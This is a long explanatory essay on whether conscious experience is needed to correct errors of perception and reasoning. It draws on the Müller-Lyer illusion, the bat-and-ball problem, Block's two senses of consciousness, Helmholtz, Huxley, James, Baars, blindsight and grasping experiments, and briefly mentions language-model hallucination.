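# Is consciousness needed to correct errors of perception and thought?

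## What the question asks

In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published a drawing of two lines that are the same length but look unequal. The line with short fins spreading outwards from its ends looks longer than the one whose fins fold back over it like arrowheads. Anyone who measures the lines will stop believing that one is longer, and won't cut a piece of wood to the wrong length because of the illusion, but "still finds one looking longer than the other", as the philosopher Jerry Fodor put it (quoted in Amir and Firestone, 2025, *Is visual perception WEIRD?*). Psychologists have long asked why the illusion survives this knowledge. Experimenters can also measure the appearance by itself. In 1901 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers gave people a sliding version of the figure and asked them to adjust it until the two lines seemed equal. The remaining difference in length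 is the size of the illusion.

People correct their own mistakes every day. They wake and realise that they were dreaming, see that what looked like a stranger in the corner is a coat, or correct a sum they got wrong. Some philosophers and scientists hold that people can do this because they are conscious. Others hold that computations make these corrections, and that the same computations could run in a system without experience. The dispute goes back to nineteenth-century psychology and now extends to machines that misclassify images and generate false statements.

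### Kinds of error

Philosophers sort errors of perception by whether there is an object to perceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception* (2009) gives the example of someone who seems to see a red object. If the object is there and is red, the perception is veridical, or accurate. If the object is there but is green, the experience is an illusion, because a real object appears other than it is. If there is no object, the experience is a hallucination.

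The difference matters for recovery because an illusion involves a real object that the person can measure, while a hallucination does not. Philosophers often define hallucination in a way that makes it even harder to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) defines it as an experience that seems to the subject exactly like a true perception, and adds that such hallucinations are merely possible events, unlike those that drugs or mental disorders cause. A person who had one could not detect it from the experience itself and would need evidence from another source, such as another sense or another witness. Real patients' hallucinations often resemble true perception less closely, and some patients know while hallucinating that the thing is not real, which clinicians call insight.

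A cognitive error is a mistake of thought, not of the senses. The standard example comes from the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* as a simple measure of one kind of cognitive ability. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. If the ball costs *b*, then *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*b* = 0.10, and the ball costs 5 cents. The answer that feels right is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes an explanation by Frederick and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and that 10 cents is about the right size.

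Almost everyone knows enough arithmetic to check this answer, but few people use it. Andrew Meyer and Frederick later tried to get people to check, in experiments that *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023) quotes at length. In one control group, 13% answered correctly. A warning that many people miss the problem raised the figure to 23%. Telling people that 10 cents was not the answer added about 20 percentage points, but many still failed. When asked to consider 5 cents, 31% gave it as their answer, and 77% did when simply asked to enter it. Meyer and Frederick suggest that people do check their answers, but only approximately, and accept one that is about right. They support this with the finding that solution rates rose from 14% to 57% as the price difference between bat and ball shrank.

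Psychologists often explain such errors by saying that quick, unconscious intuitions produce answers and slower, conscious analysis checks them. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* describes this account and reports the objection that it oversimplifies. Another difficulty is that people can be conscious of the reasoning that leads to the error. Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, notes from the same experiments that people are often aware of how they arrived at 10 cents, most of them apparently by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10.

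In machine hallucination, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, presents a false statement as fact. A typical case is a reference to an article that does not exist. The program need not perceive anything to make this error, which is more like a confident wrong answer than a vision. *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate* (Barros, 2025) compares it with human hallucination and credits human recovery to self-doubt, feedback and reflection on one's own thinking. Barros writes that people can "consciously question an illusion" by turning on a light or asking others. The paper is a theoretical comparison and reports no experiment. The dispute is over the word "consciously", because turning on a light clearly helps, but it is much less clear what being conscious adds.

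### Four steps of recovery

Recovery from any of these errors involves four steps: detecting a mismatch, finding its source, revising the judgement and changing behaviour.

| Step | Müller-Lyer lines | Bat and ball | Invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a mismatch | The lines look unequal and measure the same | The two prices add up to $1.20 | No catalogue lists the article |
| Finding its source | The fins are to blame, not a slipping ruler | The solver took the difference in price for the price of the bat | The model put together a likely title with no article behind it |
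| Revising the judgement | The viewer believes that the lines are equal | The solver concludes that the ball costs 5 cents | The system stops treating the article as real |
| Changing behaviour | The carpenter cuts equal lengths | The solver writes 5 | The system removes the reference |

A person can detect an error without correcting it. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, gave people problems in which an intuitive answer conflicts with the laws of probability, and asked how confident they were in their answers. People who gave the intuitive wrong answer were clearly less confident than people whose intuitive answer was right, so at some level they had registered the conflict. A person can also change an answer without detecting the error. Someone who writes 5 cents in the bat-and-ball problem because the experimenter asked for it may not understand why that answer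 is correct.

The first step has a weaker form, error detection, and a stronger form, error awareness. Error detection is any process that responds differently to errors than to correct responses, whether or not the person notices. Error awareness means the person can report that an error was made. The drop in confidence that De Neys and his colleagues found shows detection, but it does not show that anyone could have said what was wrong, or even that something was wrong.

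Correcting the appearance is a further result, and it often does not happen. When the light is turned on, the stranger in the corner comes to look like a coat, but the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after the viewer measures them. A viewer who has finished all four steps has corrected the judgement completely, so the persisting illusion should not count as a failure to recover.

### Two senses of "conscious"

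Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, called consciousness a "mongrel concept" and distinguished two of the concepts it covers. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, such as tasting coffee, having a headache or seeing red. "Experience" and "awareness", used alone, also refer to phenomenal consciousness. A content is access conscious when it is available to serve as a premise in reasoning, to guide action rationally and to guide speech. Block gives speech the least weight of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. The content need not be in use at the time. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, points out that Block's word is "poised", which Stoljar reads as a disposition.

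Block drew the distinction to expose a fallacy. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet correctly guess certain features of objects there. They do not reason from this information or act on it of their own accord. Several philosophers and psychologists had concluded from this that experience is what makes information usable. But these patients lack both experience and access, and the missing access is enough to explain why they do not use the information. Block allows that the loss of experience may have caused the loss of access, but the patients' behaviour alone does not prove this hypothesis.

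Studies of correction can also confuse access with experience. A person who notices a mistake, says so and corrects it has access to the fact that something was wrong, and normally has some experience of it. A study could therefore show that correction needs the access without showing that it needs the experience.

### The vocabulary of computation

Metacognition is a system's monitoring and control of its own processing. This definition does not require conscious experience. A student who feels unsure of an answer and rechecks it is exercising metacognition, and so is a program that estimates the chance that its answer is wrong and runs a second check when that chance is high.

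Relational knowledge is knowledge of how things relate to one another, such as that orange lies between red and yellow, or that one line is as long as another. Its opposite is acquaintance, the knowledge of orange that a person gets by seeing it. Someone blind from birth can learn the order of the colours without acquaintance.

The kind of statistical inference most relevant here calculates how probable a hypothesis *H* is given the data *D*, usually by the rule P(*H* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *H*) P(*H*). The probability of the hypothesis given the data is proportional to how well it predicts the data, times how probable it was beforehand. Suppose a walker at dusk starts with a 20% chance that a person is standing on the path ahead and an 80% chance that a bush is there instead. A person would produce a shape like the one ahead 90% of the time, and a bush 30% of the time. The products are 0.2 × 0.9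 = 0.18 for the person and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the bush. Dividing 0.18 by their sum, 0.42, gives a 43% chance of a person. If the walker then shines a torch on the shape, the new data can be used to update that probability in the same way.

A process is purely computational if we can specify it fully as operations on representations, such as comparing two numbers or looking up a name. This definition leaves open whether experience accompanies the process. For example, a child and a pocket calculator can both do long division, and the child may feel bored while doing it.

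### Sensitivity and criterion

Evidence of error comes in degrees, so a system that looks for errors needs a threshold for how strong the evidence must be before it reports one. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, calls this threshold the criterion and distinguishes it from sensitivity, which is how well the system tells signal from noise.

Take a checker, human or machine, that gets some amount of evidence of error from every answer it inspects. For correct answers (the noise) the evidence averages 0. For wrong answers (the signal) it averages 1.5. In both cases it varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. The checker objects whenever the evidence exceeds its criterion *c*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

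hit rate = 1 − Φ(*c* − 1.5)  and  false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*c*).

With the criterion at 0.75, halfway between the averages, the checker flags 77% of the wrong answers and 23% of the right ones. Raising the criterion to 1.5 lowers these rates to 50% and 7%, but the checker is no better at telling wrong answers from right ones, because the averages are still 1.5 apart. It would be better at this if the averages were 3 apart, since a criterion of 1.5 would then flag 93% of the wrong answers and still only 7% of the right ones.

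The distinction matters because much of the evidence about awareness consists of people saying whether they noticed something. A person who says "no" may have had no information, or may have had some but wanted more before saying "yes". Similarly, in reasoning, *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* treats a person's ability, their confidence in an answer and their threshold for acting on that confidence as distinct possible reasons why some people are more biased than others.

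### Three questions and four answers

The claim that people correct their errors because they are conscious can mean three things.

Do human beings need conscious experience to correct their errors? If a person completed one of the four steps without awareness, this would show that the step does not require experience. It would not show whether the other three do, so the evidence for each step has to be considered separately.

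Experience alone does not seem sufficient to correct errors. If it helps, it does so together with something else. People can know exactly how they reached the answer of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, hear that it is wrong, and still keep it. Someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines experiences them vividly but, without a ruler, may never suspect that they are the same length.

A much stronger claim is that any possible system would need experience to correct its errors. Facts about human beings cannot settle this, because one design may need a part that another does without. Block gives the example of a hydraulic computer, which stops working if its water drains out. An electrical computer could carry out the same operations without water, but that doesn't show that the water in the hydraulic computer does nothing. Evidence from machines is also limited, because there is no agreed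 test for experience in a machine. Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2024) warn in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* that relying on a system's reports could lead us to attribute experience to systems that lack it or deny it to systems that have it, now that artificial systems imitate human communication so well.

People give four main answers to these questions. One is that at least one step in recovering from an error requires experience, whether in humans or in anything else. A more modest answer is that experience helps humans correct their errors, but something else could take its place.

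Others hold that the computation that corrects errors makes a system conscious. On this view, the computation could not run without experience, but only because the two are the same thing described in two ways. The remaining answer is that experience accompanies the computation but has no effect on it. The same correction would happen without experience, as it would in the zombies of philosophical thought experiments, which process information as people do but experience nothing.

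Identifying consciousness with a computation requires denying that Block's two concepts, phenomenal and access consciousness, pick out separate things, and he has had critics on this point from the start. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, argued that on certain readings, which he admitted were tendentious, the two are the same psychological phenomenon. Clark, in *Access and Qualia*, makes the weaker claim that there is at least one kind of case in which, given the facts about access, nobody can conceive of the experience being absent. Neither claim is about error correction, so to conclude from either that an error-corrector is conscious, one would still have to show that correcting errors involves the right kind of access. Some error correction, such as a spelling checker's, seems not to. Evers and colleagues describe the matter as unsettled and note that if phenomenal and access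 consciousness are distinct forms of consciousness, an artificial system might have one without the other.

Behavioural experiments test some of these answers better than others. If a machine took all four steps and everyone agreed that it had no experience, that would refute both the claim that experience is needed for correction and the claim that the correcting computation makes a system conscious. But defenders of the second claim would not agree that the machine had no experience, because they would count its success as a reason to think it conscious. Those who think experience plays no part in correction would expect the same success and conclude nothing from it.

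## First answers, from Helmholtz to Baars (1860s to 1980s)

### Perception as inference

In the third volume of his *Treatise on Physiological Optics* (1867), the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz pointed out that the light entering the eye is not enough to identify what is in front of it. A small nearby object and a large distant one can cast the same image. The perceiver therefore has to infer what is there from cues, such as how hazy a thing looks or what it partly hides. Experience teaches which cues go with which objects, and after enough practice the inferences come so quickly that the perceiver notices only the result. Helmholtz called them unconscious inferences, and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, describes them as smart bets. Helmholtz recalled that as a child, before he had learned to make such inferences, he saw people high up on a church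 tower in Potsdam, took them for dolls, and asked his mother to reach up and get them.

The chapter *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology* explains that Helmholtz treated both conscious and unconscious inferences as operations that researchers could study empirically.

On this account, an illusion is a sound habit applied to an unusual case. Baars (1988), in *A cognitive theory of consciousness*, repeats one of Helmholtz's examples. If a person presses gently on one eyeball, the scene seems to jump, although it stays still during ordinary eye movements. When the eye muscles turn the eye, the image slides across the retina and the visual system allows for the movement. Pressing on the eye also slides the image, but the muscles have received no command to move, so the visual system doesn't allow for it and the scene appears to move. In the 1960s, the psychologist Richard Gregory proposed a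 similar explanation of the Müller-Lyer figure, though others have disputed it. He argued that the fins resemble the edges that meet at the corners of rooms and buildings, so viewers allow for a depth that the flat drawing does not have.

We can put numbers on such an inference. Suppose that the line with the arrowheads is 10 cm long. The eye's reading is 10 cm, with a variance (a measure of how much repeated readings would scatter) of 4. The arrowheads create an expectation of 8 cm, also with a variance of 4. If the errors of the two sources are independent and follow bell curves, Bayes's rule from the previous section reduces to an average in which each source counts in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

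estimate = (10 × 0.25 + 8 × 0.25) / (0.25 + 0.25) = 9 cm.

The line looks 1 cm too short. Now the viewer lays a ruler along it and reads 10 cm, with a variance of 0.01 and so a precision of 100:

estimate = (2.5 + 2 + 1000) / (0.25 + 0.25 + 100) ≈ 9.995 cm.

Arithmetic is enough to correct the estimate if something pools the three sources and uses the right variances. Someone who trusted the ruler no more than the eye would give the ruler a precision of 0.25 and get about 9.3 cm, which is still well short. But a pocket calculator can carry out every step, and none requires conscious experience.

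### Why the lines still look unequal

Measuring the lines changes the viewer's judgement of their lengths but not the percept, the way the lines look. If the percept came from the calculation above, the measurement would shrink the illusion from 1 cm to a twentieth of a millimetre. A stronger expectation would not explain why the illusion persists. It would make the illusion larger to begin with, but the ruler would still reduce it, because any new reading that differs from the current estimate moves the estimate unless the reading has a weight of zero.

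The philosopher Jerry Fodor generalised from this in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that the systems that process sensory input are "informationally encapsulated", meaning they work from their own inputs and a limited stock of built-in assumptions and cannot use the rest of what the person knows. He thought this design made sense because a system that searched everything its owner believed would be slow, and an animal that saw what it expected to see could miss a predator. In 1999 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a narrower claim, that beliefs cannot alter early vision, the stage that works out the shapes and layout of surfaces. He argued that beliefs can still affect what happens before this stage, by directing attention, and after it, when people recognise and judge what they see.

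This closure prevents people from using knowledge to remove the illusion, but it also helps them correct mistaken beliefs, because what they see can contradict what they believe. If people saw whatever they believed to be there, someone who wrongly believed the path was empty would see an empty path and have no mismatch to detect.

The main objection is that knowledge does seem to change appearances in other cases. Clark (2019), in *Perception As Controlled Hallucination*, describes sine-wave speech, a recording of a sentence stripped down until it sounds like beeps and whistles. After listeners hear the original sentence, most of them clearly hear the words in the stripped version. With enough practice they can understand new sentences in this form without hearing the originals first. Clark takes this to show that experience depends on both expectation and the signal, each weighted by the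 confidence placed in it. A defender of Fodor can reply that the listeners were given a sound as well as a belief, and that hearing the sentence may have retuned the auditory system from within.

Clark's theory also has to explain cases in which knowledge doesn't change what people perceive. His own example of a strong expectation is the hollow mask illusion, in which the inside of a mask of a face appears to bulge outwards when lit from behind. People who know that the mask is hollow usually still see it this way. Clark answers that the brain makes predictions at many levels, and that a person may reject some of the predictions that shape what they perceive. He compares this with placebos that relieve symptoms even in people who know that the pill is inert. He and Fodor agree here more than they seem to, since both need a process that estimates length without using what the viewer knows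 from the ruler, but they disagree about how much of perception works this way.

Neither explanation of the persistent illusion depends on whether the viewer is conscious of the ruler's reading. A viewer who is conscious of the reading and the two lines at the same moment still sees the lines as unequal, so being conscious of the evidence and the error together is not enough to correct the appearance.

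Inference may also explain correction without explaining experience. Thompson, in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, traces Clark's account to Helmholtz and accepts that it could yield testable models of the brain's part in perception. But he rejects the claim that experience is nothing but the content of the brain's predictions. He argues that the whole animal perceives, and that locating perception in the brain is like locating flight in a bird's wings.

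### Huxley's steam whistle

Helmholtz had described a great deal of mental work that goes on without awareness. The English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley went much further and denied that awareness has any effects. Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, pointed out that a pinprick shows that changes in the nerves cause sensations. He saw no evidence that sensations or decisions cause changes in the nerves. Frogs that had lost the front part of the brain still hopped and swam, though he took them to be unconscious. He concluded that the consciousness of animals is a by-product of the body's machinery and influences it no more than a steam whistle influences a locomotive's engine. He thought the same was true of humans. In his view, when a person decides to lift an arm, the feeling of deciding is a sign of the brain state that lifts it. Philosophers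 later used zombies to express much the same idea.

One of Huxley's cases was a man who corrected his own writing. The French physician Mesnet had studied F., a soldier with a head wound who had recurring spells of apparently automatic behaviour. During one of them, F. began a letter on the top sheet of a pile of ten. Someone pulled the sheet away after a line or two, and he carried on with the next one as though it were the first. The fifth sheet had only his signature on it. F. then went back to the top of this almost blank page and appeared to reread the letter, moving his lips at each word and writing corrections where the faulty words would have been. Huxley noted that if the sheets had been transparent, together they would have made a properly corrected letter.

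Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether F. was conscious in these spells. He leaned towards thinking F. was unconscious, because of the evidence from frogs. Even if Huxley was right, F. managed only some kinds of correction. When Mesnet replaced the ink with water, F. stopped writing, inspected the pen and cleaned it on his coat. Then he went back to the inkstand for more water and tried again without success. He reacted to the mismatch and tried the usual remedy, but he did not find the cause. Unlike his corrections to the letter, dealing with the water was not part of a practised routine.

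### James's steering organ

The American philosopher and psychologist William James replied to Huxley in *Are We Automata?* (1879), much of which he reused in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890). He argued that consciousness has evolved slowly, like organs that have a use. If he could find its use, Huxley's theory would fail, so he looked for a defect in the brain that consciousness could remedy.

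James thought the human brain's flexibility made it unreliable. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres responds reliably, but to only a few stimuli. It croaks once each time an experimenter pinches it under the arms, for example. A human brain can respond to tiny differences in its surroundings, but this sensitivity requires an unstable equilibrium, like that of a raindrop that lands on a ridge and may run down either side. James thought that such a brain, left to itself, would be as likely to do something crazy as something sensible. He compared its actions to throws of dice and asked whether consciousness could load the dice in favor of sensible actions.

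James answered that consciousness compares the possibilities the brain presents, picks the one that suits the person's interests and suppresses the others. It strengthens some possibilities but creates no new ones. He found the same selection in perception. A square table-top usually casts an image with two acute and two obtuse angles, yet people take the square view to be the table's real shape and treat all other views as signs of it. On this account, telling appearance from reality involves choosing which sensation to trust.

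James also offered three kinds of evidence. People are most conscious when they hesitate, for instance before a dangerous leap, and least conscious when they act from habit. An animal that has lost part of its brain behaves abnormally at first but improves from day to day, as it would if a mind were noticing and inhibiting each error. Pleasure generally goes with what is good for the body and pain with what harms it. James argued that natural selection could not have produced this match if feelings had no effects, and that a burn might then just as easily have felt pleasant.

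The first two arguments are weak, partly for reasons James himself gave. Huxley could agree that consciousness is strongest during hesitation but say that the nerve activity behind the hesitation produces it. James conceded in a footnote that the agony of suffocation might similarly be a mere symptom of blocked breathing. He also conceded that recovery from brain damage might have a purely mechanical explanation, and that an unstable brain might act appropriately on average without help from consciousness.

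The argument from pleasure and pain is harder to answer because it concerns how feelings feel, whereas the others concern what a controlling process does. A follower of Huxley can say that each kind of brain process produces its own kind of feeling, so selection for the process brings the feeling with it. But this doesn't explain why the processes that make animals withdraw from harm produce unpleasant feelings rather than pleasant ones.

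James's general case also depends on the assumption that only a conscious being can compare what is happening with what ought to happen. He wrote that a locomotive will take its train through an open drawbridge as readily as anywhere else. But many steam engines of his day had a governor, a pair of spinning weights that rose and throttled the steam when the engine ran too fast. The governor corrected departures from a set speed, and nobody supposed that it felt them. James could answer that the right speed was right only for the engineer, and that machines have no good of their own. That may be true, but a mechanism can correct departures from a standard wherever the standard comes from.

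### Troubleshooting and the global workspace

For much of the twentieth century, behaviourist psychologists thought consciousness was not a fit subject for science. George Mandler helped bring it back. According to Metapsychology's *Consciousness Recovered*, his 1975 paper "Consciousness: respectable, useful, and probably necessary" argued against their view that the concept was no help in empirical work. A course text, *When is Consciousness Helpful?*, lists three functions that Mandler gave consciousness in a 1983 address: learning, making judgements, and troubleshooting, which means dealing with unexpected situations that practised routines cannot handle. In Mandler's example, a practised driver can follow a familiar road while thinking about something else, but if the brake pedal sinks to the floor, the driver's whole attention goes to the car. Mandler's account of troubleshooting restates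 James's point about hesitation. F. failed to troubleshoot in this way when he found water in his inkstand.

Mandler's account concerns when people become conscious of a problem. Bernard Baars, an American psychologist, tried to explain how being conscious of a problem helps people solve it, and he opened his book with James's remark about an organ for steering the nervous system. In Baars's theory, the mind contains many specialised processors that work unconsciously and at the same time, each on one kind of task, such as recognising faces or parsing grammar. They share a global workspace, which contents compete to enter. A content that wins is broadcast to all the processors at once, and people are conscious of the contents that are broadcast. Baars argued that people can be conscious of so little at a time because there is only one whole system to receive these broadcasts, so each has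 to go out alone.

Baars listed "debugging" among the functions of consciousness, citing Mandler. In his theory, once a content is broadcast, any processor with relevant knowledge can check it. A processor that finds a serious flaw can compete for the workspace to interrupt, and several processors may repair the flaw together. For example, when someone tries to recall the name of the first president of the United States, they are conscious of the question but not of the search for the answer. Once a name comes to mind, many unconscious sources of knowledge can test it, including ones that did not help find it. Baars thought the same kind of check takes place in mental arithmetic, hitting a tennis ball and adjusting the loudness of one's voice.

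Baars's theory explains why becoming conscious of a mistake can help even if unconscious processes do all the repairs, but it does not imply that the repairs will succeed. In the bat-and-ball problem, most people keep the answer of 10 cents, even though they are conscious of it and know enough arithmetic to reject it. Similarly, people looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion can be conscious that the lines are equal. On the theory, that fact is then available throughout the system, but the processes that determine how long the lines look do not use it.

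### Whether experience adds anything to broadcasting

In his chapter on the functions of consciousness, Baars quoted both James's claim that consciousness is useful and Huxley's comparison of it to a steam whistle, and he sided with James. His evidence was that people lose the functions on his list, or perform them worse, when distraction, habit, anaesthesia or masking makes them unconscious of the relevant material. (Masking means showing a second image straight after the first so that the viewer does not see the first.) But on his own theory, each of these also stops the material from being broadcast. The viewer does not experience a masked word, but the word also fails to reach the rest of the system, and that failure is enough to explain why the viewer cannot check its spelling. Inferring from this that experience does the checking would be the fallacy Block described. Baars's 2011 preface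 reports brain-imaging studies that found signs of a global broadcast with conscious stimuli but not with unconscious ones. Those studies support a link between broadcasting and consciousness, but they cannot separate the two, because both are present in one condition and absent in the other.

Baars wrote that the functions he listed for consciousness belong to the entire system, including its unconscious parts. In his account of debugging, unconscious processors find and repair the flaw, while consciousness distributes information, which a computer can also do. Hearsay-II, a speech recognition program built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s, already worked on this plan. Separate modules for sounds, words and grammar wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard", where other modules could read and revise them, and the program corrected some of its own wrong guesses. Unless Hearsay-II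 had experiences, which few people would claim, a shared workspace can support error correction without experience. Later researchers modelled parts of the workspace in artificial neural networks, and some have looked for similar structures in language models.

One reply to this conclusion is that the program's workspace was too simple, and that the richer broadcasting found in people is the same thing as experience. Another is that human correction involves something Hearsay-II lacked. *An Error-Theory of Consciousness* (Perlis, 1994) gives a version of the second reply. Perlis argued that to recognise its own error, an agent has to see that its picture of the world is only a belief, and then represent the actual world as possibly different. Unlike a thermostat that switches off the heating, a person who thinks "I believed that was a stranger, but it is a coat" does this. Perlis held that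 consciousness makes this possible. But he also proposed computational mechanisms for consciousness, so his theory would count a program that had them as conscious. Someone who doubted that the program had experiences could accept his account of the mechanisms without calling the program conscious.

Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, draws a distinction that these theories need. Being awake and conscious of things is plainly useful to a person, but it is much less clear how it helps for a particular thought or perception to be conscious, when the same state could have occurred unconsciously. For errors, this means comparing a conscious thought that something is wrong with an unconscious state that carries the same information. Baars's theory predicts that the unconscious state could guide the processor that produced it and any others directly connected to it, but could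 not bring in the rest of what the person knows without a broadcast.

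## Corrections made without awareness (1973 to now)

Testing whether a conscious thought does more than an unconscious state with the same content requires people who have information without being aware of it. Experimenters have looked for such people among patients with brain damage, healthy people reaching for objects, and people who press the wrong key in a fast task. Early results suggested that much correction happens without awareness, but critics replied each time that the participants may have noticed more than they reported.

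### Blindsight

Most signals from the eyes reach the rest of the cortex through the primary visual cortex, at the back of the head. A person who loses this area on one side of the brain goes blind in the opposite half of the visual field. In 1973 Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost asked patients with such damage to guess where a light had appeared in the blind area. The patients said they saw nothing, yet they could move their eyes towards the light (reviewed in Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022, *The nature of blindsight*). *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits this study with the first demonstration that people can locate things they say they cannot see.

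The following year the British psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues reported their tests of a patient known as DB. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes these tests. When DB guessed where a light had flashed and tried to look there, his eye movements matched its position only weakly. When he reached for the place with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also tell an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, well above chance, and he did better with larger shapes. He reported no visual experience of the lights or the shapes. Weiskrantz's team called the ability blindsight.

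Derrien and colleagues trace blindsight to routes from the eye that bypass the primary visual cortex. One runs through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps steer the eyes. Another runs from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to an area of cortex specialised for motion. In a study of 17 patients with damage to the primary visual cortex, everyone with blindsight still had this route from the thalamus. Healthy people have the same routes and use them to guide eye movements without awareness.

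Some patients, including DB, said in later tests that they had a feeling of something in the blind field, though it was not like seeing. Researchers call blindsight with such a feeling type II and blindsight without it type I. Only type I would be vision without any experience.

Soon after the first studies, critics argued that the patients could see, but very poorly, and were too cautious to say so. A simple calculation shows how caution could produce the results. If a flash gives the patient evidence averaging 1.5 and an empty interval gives evidence averaging 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, a patient who says "I saw it" only when the evidence exceeds 3 will report 7% of the flashes and almost never report one that did not happen. If the experimenter instead flashes the light in one of two intervals and requires the patient to choose between them, the patient can pick the interval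 with more evidence, without needing a criterion, and will be right with probability Φ(1.5/√2), or 86% of the time. The patient would seem blind in the first task and sighted in the second, although the signal was equally strong in both.

The philosopher Ian Phillips has developed this objection most fully. He argues that the patients have conscious vision in the blind field, but so degraded that they do not acknowledge it, and that their criterion for acknowledging it is strict and unstable. Two single-patient studies support him. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing*, first reproduced the usual findings with a patient called GR. They then let GR describe each experience on a finer scale than "seen" or "not seen", and concluded that GR's vision was weak but conscious. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, asked SL, a patient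 whose left primary visual cortex was completely destroyed, to judge the orientation, colour, contrast and motion of stimuli. When SL could describe her experience in only two ways, she called some of her correct answers guesses. On a scale with intermediate steps, she reported a faint experience on such trials, and she was accurate only when she reported some awareness.

Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested whether caution could explain the whole pattern. They calculated sensitivity separately from yes-or-no answers and from forced choices. Caution alone should not affect sensitivity, so the two figures should have agreed, but the figure from forced choices was higher. The patients seemed to have information that they could use to choose between two options but not to detect that anything was there. However, a criterion that varied from trial to trial could produce the same difference. If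 the criterion in the example above varied with a spread of 1, the yes-or-no answers would give a sensitivity of 1.5/√2, or about 1.06, while the forced choices would still give 1.5. Azzopardi and Cowey thought that an extreme criterion accounted for part of what they found.

Other results are harder for Phillips to explain. Derrien and colleagues report that when experimenters match the difficulty so that patients answer equally well on both sides, patients still report awareness only on the sighted side. If blindsight were just weak normal vision, equal accuracy should bring roughly equal awareness. Phillips could answer that patients who have long thought of half their visual field as blind apply a stricter criterion for reporting awareness there. That would explain the reports, but not why, according to *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception*, patients do better on the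 blind side with certain stimuli.

The evidence comes from very few patients, and they probably do not all have the same condition. GR and SL seem to have had faint experiences that crude questioning did not detect. Derrien and colleagues describe a further group, made up of half the patients in one study, who could sense that something had appeared in the blind field but could not say anything about it, even when forced to choose. They call this "blindsense" and admit that it is disputed. If it is real, asking whether a patient is aware may be too simple, because the feeling that something is there and the ability to identify it can each occur alone.

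### Reaching for a target that moves

Healthy people also make corrections they do not notice. In 1986 Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc asked people to point at a light in the dark without seeing their own hand. When someone points at a light off to one side, the eyes jump to it while the hand is starting to move. On some trials the experimenters shifted the light a few centimetres during this jump. The participants did not notice the shift, yet their hands went to the light's new position. These movements took no longer than movements to a light that had been there from the start, so people were correcting the movement as they made it, not adding a second one afterwards.

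People miss such shifts because the visual system allows for eye movements, as Helmholtz's eyeball example showed. When the eyes jump, the visual system discounts a small real movement of the target along with the sliding of the whole image. But the system that guides the arm can still use the position of the light after the eyes land. Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013), in *Error awareness and the insula*, describe a common account of such control, in which the brain predicts the result of a movement from the command it sent to the muscles. A difference between this prediction and the incoming signals indicates that the movement is going wrong.

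The pointing experiment shows that a person who is aware of a goal can correct course without being aware of missing it. It does not show that someone unaware of the target could have reached for it, because the participants were conscious of the light and of their intention to touch it. DB's reaching is closer to that case, though it is open to Phillips's objection. A cautious criterion for reporting awareness is a weaker objection to the pointing experiment than to blindsight. Even if some participants had a faint impression that the light had moved, that impression would have to explain a smooth adjustment that took no extra time, and people do not usually respond that way to something they have noticed and thought about.

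### Grasping the Ebbinghaus discs

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical disc surrounded by large ones. In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale tested the illusion with real discs that people could pick up. According to *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, 2023), the experimenters first found how much two discs had to differ in size for each person to judge them equal. They then told half of the participants to pick up the left disc if the two looked the same and the right disc if they looked different, and gave the other half the opposite rule, so each person's choice showed whether the discs looked the same to them. The experimenters also measured how far the finger and thumb opened on the way to the disc, which normally depends on the size of the object. People's choices followed the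 illusion, but they seemed to open their fingers to fit the disc's real size.

Goodale and his colleagues concluded that the brain forms separate representations of an object for perceiving it and for acting on it. But the illusion also affected grip in their experiment. Smeets, Pennekamp and colleagues (2022), in *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions in grasping*, point out that the effect on grip in the 1995 data was about 65% of the effect on perception. They explain that even this figure may be too low, because people open their fingers only about 0.8 mm wider when an object is 1 mm larger. Dividing the effect on grip by 0.8 to correct for this raises the figure to 81%. The perceptual effect may also be too high, because people compared two discs in contrasting surroundings but picked up only one. When experimenters changed the perceptual task to allow for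 this, the perceptual effect fell to the size of the effect on grip.

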